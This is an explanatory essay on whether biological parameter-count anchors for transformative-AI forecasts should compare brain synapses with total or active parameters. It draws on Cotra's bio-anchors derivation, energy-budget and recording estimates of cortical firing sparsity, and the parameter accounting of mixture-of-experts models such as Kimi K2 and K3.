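# Total or active parameters? Sparse brains, mixture-of-experts models and parameter-count anchors

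## What is a parameter-count anchor, and what does it assume about how parameters are used?

A parameter-count anchor is an estimate, based on the size or computing power of the human brain, of how large an AI model must be for its use to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Size largely determines what a model costs to train and run, so forecasters can combine the anchor with trends in budgets and computing prices to estimate when somebody could afford to build such a model.

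Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, traces the approach from I. J. Good in 1966 through Hans Moravec in 1998 to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Forecasters in the 1990s expected human-level AI once falling prices brought a computer as powerful as the brain down to $1,000 or $10,000. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Cotra objected that this leaves out the cost of finding the program that the computer should run. In machine learning, that search is training, and her report, which she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate its cost. The parameter count affects that cost because bigger models need more training data.

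Cotra's median date was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander judged this about twenty years too late and attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year and later data put at 200%. He was less critical of the anchors, though he said their average may have been right by luck. The anchors Cotra weighted most heavily also assume that a model uses every parameter at every step, which Alexander's review leaves open. Brains do not work this way, and many of the largest language models no longer do.

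### Parameters, synapses and FLOP

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The results become the next layer's input. The stored numbers are the parameters, and training adjusts them.

The usual biological counterpart of a parameter is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another. When a neuron fires, it sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike, and its effect on each receiving neuron depends on the strength of the synapse between them. Learning changes synaptic strengths much as training changes parameters. The human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

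Language models read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, usually for one token. A FLOP, the unit of computational work, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. In one pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs two million FLOP. Roughly the same ratio holds for a whole model, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

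Training takes about three times as much computation per token as the forward pass alone. The model predicts the next token of a text by giving a probability to every candidate. The training loss (per-token cross-entropy) measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. In every layer, this takes two more calculations the size of the forward one. The first finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue into the layer before, and the second finds how it depends on the layer's own parameters. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter per token, making 6 in all, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters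 and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3e23 FLOP.

These rules of thumb leave out the comparisons between tokens in a model's attention layers, which take FLOP but use no parameters. Researchers also do not all count FLOP and parameters the same way. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of work on scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data), lists 15 papers that do not describe how training FLOP or parameters were counted, although the choice can change the results significantly.

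The factors of 2 and 6 apply to every parameter only in a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The compute it uses per token depends on its active parameters, the ones used on that token, while the memory it needs depends on its total parameters. In a dense model the two counts are the same, so there is no need to specify which is meant.

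### From brain compute to a parameter count

Three of the six anchors in Cotra's report are neural network anchors, which share one estimate of model size and differ in how much experience goes into a single training example. She gives the three a combined 65% of her probability, based on the weights in a 2022 summary from Epoch AI. Her calculation for them starts with computation and brings in parameters only at a late step.

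The anchor starts from an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Cotra explained on AXRP that her central estimate is 1 to 10 FLOP each time a synapse fires, with each synapse firing about once a second. This gives about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Computation inside neurons could add a good deal per neuron without changing the total much, because synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one. The estimate is based on a report that her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote for what is now Coefficient Giving. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

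For the model, she allowed ten times as much, or about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten, but human designs tend to lag behind evolved ones (on AXRP she compared cameras with eyes), and she put that penalty at a couple of orders of magnitude. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second gets through a thousand subjective seconds in each real one, and its FLOP/s must be divided by a thousand to compare it with a brain.

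To get from FLOP to parameters, Cotra needed to know how much work each parameter does per second, and she split that into two factors. One is the FLOP per parameter in a single forward pass. She put it at 1 to 100 for typical networks: a plain feedforward network sits near 2, and a convolutional network, the kind that many image systems use, sits higher because it applies the same parameters at many places in a picture. The other is the number of forward passes per second at human speed, which she put at 0.1 to 10. She had three reasons for that range:

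- Each synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second, so if parameters resemble synapses, a model should use each parameter about that often.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one, so a language model that handles one token per pass needs a few passes a second.
- Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and nearer 100 in fighter pilots and professional gamers, which would call for 4 to 10 passes a second if each pass is one action.

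Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters, with a logarithmic midpoint of 1e15. Cotra leaned towards more FLOP per parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data and developers would push in that direction. She divided 1e16 by about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude) to get her median of about 3e14 parameters.

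Thirty FLOP per parameter per second is high for a language model. A dense model uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so at four tokens a second it uses 8 FLOP per parameter per second. At that rate, 1e16 FLOP per second would correspond to about 1.2e15 parameters, four times Cotra's median. To reach 30, the model would have to make some 15 passes a second, which is outside her range. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in the report, and *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released it, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

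Cotra's treatment of uncertainty has a larger effect on what follows. For simplicity, she gave the parameter count the same probability distribution as the compute, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude. This replaces her four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the ratio between the two with a constant.

### The training formula

With size in hand, Cotra computes the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

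The last two terms, K × P^α, give the number of training examples. H converts examples into subjective seconds, and F converts those seconds into FLOP.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | about 1e16 |
| H | effective horizon length: subjective seconds of experience per training example | medians of 32 seconds (short), 8.8 hours (medium), 1 year (long) |
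| P | number of parameters | about 3e14 |
| K | constant that sets the overall amount of data | 1,700 |
| α | exponent that sets how fast data grows with parameters | 0.8 |

The horizon is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. That might be one sentence for a model that answers true-or-false questions about single sentences, or months of data for a model that learns to run a research project. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

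The values of K and α come from the second part of Cotra's report, and she uses them in a worked example in the third. Jacob Hilton gives the same exponent in a comment under a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which reported that data seems to grow faster with model size than this exponent implies. With 3e14 parameters, K × P^α comes to about 6.5e14 examples, roughly two per parameter. At a horizon of one year, the formula then gives 2e38 FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 1e38 for long horizons. For short horizons, the same inputs give 2e32, which is further from her 1e31. She draws K and α from distributions in the full model, so single values reproduce its results only roughly.

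Model size enters this formula twice, once through F and once through P. Cotra's genome anchor shows how much P matters. It keeps F at 1e16 but sets P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its median training cost is about 3e33 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon neural network anchor, even though it assumes a horizon of about five years on average. Cotra was sceptical that anyone could soon design such a model, since it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter per step, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. Still, her framework allows compute and parameters to vary separately, although the neural network anchors tie them together.

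### The synapse count as a by-product

The factor of ten in Cotra's comparison between a transformative model and the human brain applies to compute. Popular accounts make it easy to think that she set the number of parameters equal to the number of synapses. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes a model as a digital brain with "digital-versions-of-synapses" and reports the assumption that a transformative model would be about ten times the size of a human brain. A reader who takes size to mean synapses will wrongly conclude that she assumed 1e15 to 1e16 parameters.

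Her median does fall within the range of synapse counts, and she observes that this result is slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the brain. This overlap depends on the tenfold allowance for inferior design. Without that allowance, F would be 1e15 and P about 3e13, below the bottom of the synapse range.

Her worked example makes the order of derivation plainer still. It concerns a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does, and it takes the mouse as a rough upper bound. A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses and so, on her conversion, runs on about 1e12 FLOP/s. She gives the model a tenth of that compute, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Had she matched parameters to synapses, a tenth of a mouse would have meant 1e11 parameters. She writes 3e9, which is the compute divided by 30. (The sum as printed has 1e11 in the place of P, but the total she states, 2e25 FLOP,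 comes out only with 3e9. F and P are easy to confuse when one is a fixed multiple of the other.)

### Where density enters

The derivation does use synapses to estimate passes per second. Cotra treats parameters as "broadly analogous to the synapses in the brain" and applies the synapses' firing rate to them, a step that works only for a dense model.

Two rates are in play. The step rate is how many times per second the system as a whole takes in something new and responds. The use rate is how many times per second an average connection takes part. They are related by

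use rate = step rate × fraction of connections used per step

A dense model uses every parameter in every step, so its step rate and use rate are equal. Speech and reaction times are evidence about the step rate, while synaptic firing is evidence about the use rate. Cotra pools all three as estimates of forward passes per second, which is sound if every connection takes part in every step but otherwise mixes two quantities. Suppose a system takes ten steps a second and uses a tenth of its connections in each. Its average connection is active once a second, matching the firing rates, and it responds every 100 milliseconds, matching the fighter pilots' reaction times. A dense model cannot match both. At one pass a second it would react too slowly, and at ten it would use its parameters ten times as often as the system it imitates.

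Cotra knew that the ratio could vary. She calls it a rough empirical relationship and names an exception on each side, though neither affects her numbers. One is the chess computer Deep Blue, which did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters. The other is GShard, an MoE model that leaves most of its parameters idle on any one pass. Treating the MoE design as an exception was reasonable in July 2020, because Google researchers had published GShard only the month before and GPT-3 was dense.

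Once such models are the norm, F no longer determines P. Compute per second fixes the number of active parameters, because only those use FLOP, but it doesn't limit how many more the model stores. The active fraction a, which is active parameters divided by total parameters, was about 0.03 in the sparsest large models of 2025. If Cotra's 3e14 is the active count, a model with that fraction stores 1e16 parameters, ten to a hundred times the number of synapses in a brain. If 3e14 is the total, the model uses only about 1e13 parameters per token. At her 30 FLOP per parameter per second, it then runs on 3e14 FLOP per subjective second, which is less than her estimate for the brain and far less than the 1e16 the calculation started from.

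The formula does not specify whether P counts total or active parameters. The scaling law that later forecasters adopted does not specify this either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* states that law for a dense transformer (the standard design of language models), with a single N for the number of parameters. With F held at 1e16 and a at 0.03, using total instead of active parameters in P^0.8 multiplies the training data, and therefore the training compute, by about 16.

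## How many of the brain's synapses are in use at any moment?

A synapse carries a signal when the neuron on its sending side fires, so the share of synapses in use depends on how often neurons fire. Researchers cannot record a random sample of neurons from a healthy human brain, so forecasters estimate the firing rate indirectly, by dividing the brain's energy supply by the energy a spike uses. This gives an average rate of at most about one spike per second. The energy supply also limits how many neurons can be active at once.

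### The energy budget

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, applied the method to the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He expressed energy use in molecules of ATP, which cells break down to release energy. During a spike, charged particles flow across the membranes of the neuron that fires and the neurons that receive its signal, and molecular pumps use ATP to move them back. Lennie scaled up figures for rats to account for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human neurons. He estimated that each spike uses 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of this ATP goes to currents in the receiving neurons, and a third to carrying the spike along the axon, the neuron's output fibre.

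Measurements of glucose consumption imply that the cortex uses about 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute. The pumps take about half, or 1.7e21. Most of their share (1.3e21) goes on maintaining the voltage of cells at rest, which leaves 3.9e20 per minute for spikes. The pumps use 2.2e9 molecules per spike, since the rest of a spike's cost goes on releasing and recycling chemical transmitter. With 1.9e10 neurons in the cortex, the sum is

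average rate = 3.9e20 / (60 × 2.2e9 × 1.9e10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

or one spike about every six seconds. A neuron engaged in a task fires much faster than that. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. If all other neurons stayed silent, the cortex could afford one neuron in 312 at that rate, about 0.3%. He put the limit more loosely at under 1%, and it appears in that form in comparisons of brains and computers such as *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016).

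The 0.16 Hz estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to small errors in either. A 10% error in the energy used at rest would change it by a third. Lennie calculated that the rate would fall to 0.02 Hz if the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, and rise to 0.30 Hz if they used 60%. When he set several inputs at once to values that reduce the energy needed per spike or increase the energy available, he got 0.94 Hz, enough for about one neuron in 53 to fire at 50 Hz.

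The upper bound is firmer. *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a page from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, notes that even if nearly all the energy went to signalling, the rate would be only eight times Lennie's, or 1.3 Hz. This bound is useful because researchers disagree widely about the share of energy used by spikes. Lennie's figure is 13%, whereas *The restless brain* estimates that 60–80% of the whole brain's energy goes to transmitter cycling triggered by spikes, though it warns about the basis for the estimate. If that share held in the cortex, it would support a rate of 0.7 to 1 Hz, using Lennie's figure for the energy per spike.

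### Why the rodent budget allows more

Lennie took his rat figures from *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), in which Attwell and Laughlin predicted that an energy-efficient brain would keep at most 15% of its neurons active at once, nearly fifty times Lennie's 0.3%.

Much of the difference comes from what each number measures. Attwell and Laughlin looked for the fraction of active neurons that lets a group represent the most things per unit of energy. A group can represent more things if more of its neurons may fire together, but each active neuron uses energy. Lennie's 0.3% is the fraction that the whole cortex has enough energy to sustain. He also applied the efficiency argument to human neurons and got 1–4% for groups that represent between 100 and 1,000 different things. A busy region could run at that level only if most of the cortex stayed quiet.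 He calculated that if 3% of neurons were strongly active in each busy region, less than a tenth of the cortex could be busy at once.

The rodent budget and Lennie's human estimate also cover different animals. The rodent budget assumes an average rate of 4 Hz, while Lennie solved for the rate. Rats can sustain more firing because their spikes use less energy and their cortex burns glucose about three times as fast as a human's. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. With equal energy budgets, human neurons would have to fire less only if each spike used more energy. That premise rests on Lennie's scaling from rats, in which AI Impacts had little confidence.

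Later measurements have changed estimates of how much energy a spike uses. The early budgets assumed that four times the minimum charge enters a neuron when it fires, a factor taken from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with 1.24, based on recordings from mammals, and the spike's share of signalling energy fell from 47% to 21%. The same correction to Lennie's figures would raise his average firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz. A second correction lowers the average. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early budgets also set the chance that a spike releases transmitter too low, and so underestimated the energy synapses use. Lennie had assumed that half of all transmissions fail. At a failure rate of 20%, his average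 drops to 0.12 Hz.

*Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses about 3.5 watts for communication (spikes and transmitter release) and about 0.1 watts for computation (the processing of incoming signals within neurons). On this division, energy limits how many signals neurons can send far more than what they do with the signals they receive.

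### What electrodes find

Recordings usually show higher firing rates than the energy budgets, partly because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. For decades, experimenters lowered a metal electrode through the cortex until it detected spikes, so they didn't record neurons that stayed quiet as it passed. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015), the engineer David Robinson pointed out in 1968 that an electrode should pass close enough to detect about 200 cells, yet researchers were lucky to record five.

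*Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) reviews methods that reduce this bias. In juxtacellular recording, a glass pipette touches one cell at a time, whether or not the cell is firing. Of 106 neurons recorded this way in the mouse cortex, 14 fired less than once in 100 seconds, and the slower half of the sample produced only 4.1% of the spikes. Silicon probes record hundreds of neurons at once without searching for active ones. In probe recordings from mouse visual cortex, the slower half produced 8.7% of the spikes, which suggests that probes still miss quiet cells. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka and colleagues (2008) used a pipette method in awake rats and found that a sound typically made only about 5% of neurons fire at a high rate.

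Even the less biased recordings do not match Lennie's average. The curve that Levenstein and Okun fitted to the mouse neurons that were not silent has a mean of about 8.5 Hz, more than fifty times his figure. Part of the gap may be explained by spikes using less energy than Lennie estimated. The sample also came from a sensory area, where activity is likely to be high.

Human data are closer to Lennie's estimate but are more affected by selection bias. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 1,854 units in 28 neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 Hz, and the middle half of the units fired at between 0.8 and 5.0 Hz. Because the rates are log-normally distributed, with a few fast neurons raising the average, those quartiles imply a mean of about 5 Hz. Some units combined the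 spikes of several neurons, which inflates the figure, and many electrodes were in the hippocampus and amygdala, outside the neocortex that Lennie studied.

If we accept the 5 Hz figure, four silent neurons for each recorded one would lower the average to 1 Hz, and about thirty would lower it to 0.16 Hz. Robinson's five cells in 200 are consistent with either average, so we can't tell from the human recordings which is closer to the truth.

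Newer probes have not removed the problem. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026) used probes with 384 active contacts to record through the depth of the human cortex during awake surgery, but in tissue that surgeons then removed to treat epilepsy. Some studies also discard quiet data. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* (2026) left out one of three patients because the recording contained very little spiking. *Differential encoding of temporally evolving color patterns across nearby V1 neurons* (2023) automatically dropped units that fired below 0.5 Hz, a threshold three times Lennie's average. These exclusions may suit the studies' own purposes, but they make the data a poor source for an average firing rate.

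### Population and lifetime sparseness

An average rate leaves open how activity is spread over neurons and over time. Population sparseness concerns a single moment, when few neurons fire and the rest are quiet. Lifetime sparseness concerns a single neuron, which responds on few occasions out of many. Neuroscientists often measure both with a formula from Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls:

a = (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)

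For population sparseness, rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i at one moment and n is the number of neurons. For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is one neuron's response to stimulus i and n is the number of stimuli. A lower value of a means sparser activity. It is 0.1 if a tenth of the entries share one rate and the rest are zero, and 1 if all the entries are equal. The formula doesn't require a threshold for what counts as active, which helps when rates vary smoothly from very low to very high.

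Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness can differ. If 1% of neurons fired constantly and the others never did, population sparseness would be 0.01 at every moment, while each active neuron would have a lifetime value of 1. If all neurons instead fired together 1% of the time, each would have a lifetime value of 0.01, and population sparseness would be 1 whenever they fired. The difference matters when comparing stored connections with used ones. If the same 1% of neurons did all the firing, the synapses made by the other 99% would never carry a signal, whereas if neurons took turns, every synapse would be used at some point.

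Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, found evidence that different images strongly activate different small groups of neurons. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques and used a fluorescent calcium indicator to measure the responses of 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other, all in an upper layer of the primary visual cortex. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's peak response. On average, an image drew strong responses from 0.49% of these neurons in the first monkey and 0.42% in the second, but most neurons responded strongly to at least one image.

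An average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. With this measure, these lifetime figures must match the population figures, though Tang and colleagues present the match as a result. Both averages are the same number of strong responses divided by the same number of neuron–image pairs, and the small difference in the second monkey is due to rounding.

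Their 0.5% also leaves out activity that carries information. They trained a decoder, a program that guesses from the neurons' responses which of the 2,250 images the monkey saw. With all responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%. To get within 1% of full performance, the decoder needed the strongest 30–40%. The share of neurons "in use" for an image could therefore be 0.5% or 40%, depending on how much of the information one wants to account for.

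### Counting spikes instead of active synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, avoided the need for such a threshold. For signalling at synapses, he multiplied three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

He used 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and a rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Experts he interviewed tended to assume 1 to 10 Hz, but he gave most weight to energy-based estimates such as Lennie's. For the last factor, he used 1 to 100 FLOP. The low end reflects the simplest view, in which a spike arriving at a synapse requires a single addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high end allows for details such as how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Multiplying the three factors gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

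A synapse adds nothing to this total unless a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption" and contrasts it with simulations that update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond, such a simulation would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes that arrive. Because his estimate counts a synapse only when it receives a spike, multiplying the estimate by the fraction of active synapses would discount for sparse firing twice. The same is true of Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, which she based on Carlsmith's work.

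Some of the brain's computation may not be sparse in this way. A neuron has to combine its inputs to determine whether it fires, and many models recalculate this for every neuron at every time step, even though most synapses are idle. Carlsmith cites simple neuron models that take 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to between 5e14 and 1.3e15 FLOP/s, more than the 1e14 FLOP/s that 1e14 synapses would need at 1 Hz and 1 FLOP per spike. He counts these firing decisions separately.

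A spike that reaches a synapse doesn't always cause it to release transmitter. The probability ranges from less than 10% at some synapses to more than 90% at others. If a synapse counts as used only when it releases transmitter, then at Lennie's failure rate of one half, 1e14 arriving spikes per second produce 5e13 uses. Spikes also normally have no electrical effect at "silent" synapses, which may release transmitter but lack the receptors that would respond at the receiving neuron's resting voltage.

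### The time-window problem

Estimates of the active share of neurons range from Lennie's 0.3% to about half. *Balanced Active Core in Heterogeneous Neuronal Networks* cites figures of about half for the neurons that fired during a task in one column of rodent cortex, and about 10% for the neurons that respond to a given odour in a smell-processing area. The estimates differ partly because they use different thresholds for counting a neuron as active, and partly because they cover different lengths of time. A neuron that is silent for ten milliseconds may well fire within the next ten seconds.

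Suppose each of 1e14 synapses carries one spike per second on average, at random moments. The chance that a synapse carries no spike in a window of t seconds is exp(−t), so the share that carries at least one is 1 − exp(−t). The table gives this share for several windows, along with the shares for Lennie's rate of 0.16 Hz and for uneven rates that average 1 Hz.

| Window | Spikes through synapses (at 1 Hz) | Share used: all at 1 Hz | Share used: all at 0.16 Hz | Share used: uneven rates, mean 1 Hz |
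|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1e12 | 1.0% | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 100 ms | 1e13 | 9.5% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 s | 1e14 | 63% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 s | 1e15 | over 99.9% | 80% | 72% |
| 1 min | 6e15 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 85% |

At an average of 1 Hz, spikes pass through synapses at 1e14 per second in every row, but the share of synapses used ranges from 1% to nearly all. The brain therefore has a definite event rate but no single number of active synapses. A dense or MoE language model avoids this ambiguity because a forward pass has a beginning and an end, whereas the brain has no standard clock to mark off such steps.

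The share of synapses in use depends on the time window, and there are several natural choices. A spike affects the receiving neuron for something like 20 milliseconds, and at a firing rate of 1 Hz about 2% of synapses carry a spike in that time. Over a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, the share is 22%. Both windows are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of eleven, even without counting uncertainty about the firing rate.

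The same formula helps explain Lennie's very low figure. If neurons fired at random at 0.16 Hz, about 3% would fire at least once in 200 milliseconds. Lennie instead assigned the same number of spikes to a few neurons that each fired ten times, and so arrived at 0.3%.

Real neurons do not share one rate. The last column uses the gamma distribution that Levenstein and Okun fitted to the non-silent mouse neurons, a curve with many slow neurons and a long tail of fast ones. Its shape parameter, k, is about 0.38. With the mean rescaled to 1 Hz, the share used in t seconds becomes

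1 − (1 + t/k)^(−k)

This assumes that human rates are as uneven as those in the mouse, and that fast and slow neurons make equally many synapses.

Uneven firing rates hardly matter in a short window, because few synapses carry a second spike within 10 or even 100 milliseconds, whatever their rate. Over a second, unevenness lowers the active share from 63% to 39%, because fast neurons reuse the same synapses while slow neurons have yet to fire. In a population with a mean rate of 1 Hz, if the slower half of neurons produces 4.1% of the spikes, as in the juxtacellular recordings, those neurons average 0.08 Hz, or one spike every 12 seconds. Neurons also fire in bursts, with less than 10 milliseconds between spikes, which lowers the share further at a given average rate, even in short windows. Synchrony between neurons makes the active share vary more from moment to moment but doesn't change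 its average, because each synapse still has the same chance of carrying a spike in a window of a given length.

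## How does a mixture-of-experts model store more parameters than it uses?

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is a single block of parameters that every token goes through. In an MoE model, experts replace that block, and each token goes through only a few of them.

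### One token's path through a layer

By the time a token reaches an MoE layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, x. In Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, the list has 7,168 entries. A small set of parameters, the router, multiplies x by one row of weights for each expert and so gives every expert a score. The model runs the k experts with the highest scores. Each is a small feed-forward network that turns x into a new list of the same length, and the layer adds up these lists in proportion to the scores:

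y = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(x), with wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, sᵢ is its score, and both sums run over the k chosen experts only.

The router selects experts separately for each token in each MoE layer. K2 has 60 MoE layers with 384 experts each, or 23,040 in total. A token passes through eight of these per layer, or 480 in total. Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token. K2 has one in each MoE layer.

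Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) warns that these imbalances compound during training, cause sudden jumps in the loss and leave the model with fewer useful parameters than it stores. One remedy, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents as new, adds a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias rises a little for experts that received too few tokens and falls for those that received too many.

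Suppose k is 2 and the three best experts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. The first two run, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the third has received too few tokens and its bias has risen to 0.1, its adjusted score is 0.65, so it runs instead of the second. The weights still come from the original scores, without the bias, so the third expert's weight is 0.55 / (0.9 + 0.55), or 0.38.

Sarkar and colleagues add some randomness to the choice of experts, so that those just below the cut-off are also trained. If the balancing works, each of K2's experts receives about 2% of the 15.5 trillion training tokens, which is still some 320 billion.

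### Counting parameters and FLOP

Let P be the number of parameters in one routed expert, E the number of routed experts per layer, and L the number of MoE layers. Let N_always be everything that every token uses: attention, shared experts, routers, any dense layers, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Then

N_tot = N_always + L × E × P

N_act = N_always + L × k × P

and the active fraction a is N_act / N_tot. An extra expert adds P parameters to each layer's store but only one row of router weights to the work. In K2 that means 44 million parameters stored and 7,168 used.

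The 44 million comes from the dimensions in the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The model's experts are 2,048 units wide, and if each has the three weight matrices of the usual gated design, P is 3 × 7,168 × 2,048. The routed experts then hold 60 × 384 × P, or 1.015 trillion parameters, of which a token uses 60 × 8 × P, or 21.1 billion. The report gives an active total of 32.6 billion, which leaves 11.5 billion for N_always. Adding N_always to the routed experts gives 1.026 trillion, about 1% less than the report's 1.04 trillion. The active fraction is 32.6 billion / 1.04 trillion, or 0.031.

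The rules of thumb for FLOP still apply if N_act replaces N. K2 needs about 2 × 32.6 billion, or 65 billion, FLOP to process a token after training, and its training took about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0e24, FLOP. A dense model with as many stored parameters would need 32 times as much in both cases. K2 stores six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than a fifth of the computation per token.

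The factor of 2 is too low for long texts because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens. K2 has 64 attention heads, each of which makes its own set of comparisons. According to *Kimi K2*, using 128 heads would have raised the FLOP by 83% on a text of 128,000 tokens. Doubling the heads doubles only the computation they do, so the existing 64 must account for about 83% of the total at that length. The computation per active parameter is then several times the usual 2 FLOP.

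### Two meanings of sparsity

Papers define a model's sparsity differently. Sarkar and colleagues define it as the share of parameters not used for a given token, 1 − a. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, define it as the share of experts not used, 1 − k/E, as did Samira Abnar and colleagues in the scaling law that Sarkar's group adapted. *Kimi K2* defines it as the ratio E/k, which is 48 for that model.

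For K2, the first definition gives 96.9% and the second 97.9%, so the model uses 3.1% of its parameters but only 2.1% of its routed experts. A reader who mistook 48 for the ratio of total to active parameters would conclude that K2 uses 22 billion parameters per token, a third too few.

The gap comes from N_always, which counts in full among the active parameters however many experts the model has. As long as N_always is small beside the total,

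a ≈ (k/E) × (1 + N_always / (L × k × P))

and in K2 the bracket is about 1.5. It can be smaller. One of Li and colleagues' test models, with 30 million active parameters out of 550 million, leaves 95.4% of its experts and 94.5% of its parameters idle.

The two measures can give different answers about which of two models is sparser. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on K2's successor, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 104 billion of them and 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 does but a larger share of its parameters.

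| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts used per layer | 8 of 384 (2.1%) | 16 of 896 (1.8%) |
| MoE layers | 60 | 92 |
| Parameters per routed expert | 44 million | 33 million |
| Parameters stored in routed experts | 1.01 trillion | 2.72 trillion |
| Routed-expert parameters used per token | 21.1 billion | 48.6 billion |
| Other active parameters | 11.5 billion | 55.4 billion |
| Active fraction | 3.1% | 3.7% |

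The K3 column combines the layer count on Moonshot's Kimi model card with the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently. K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 for its routed experts, which makes them smaller than K2's. Its two shared experts work on all 7,168 numbers and contribute 12 billion active parameters. Attention and other parts that every token uses contribute most of the rest. Less than half of K3's active parameters are therefore in its routed experts, compared with about two thirds in K2.

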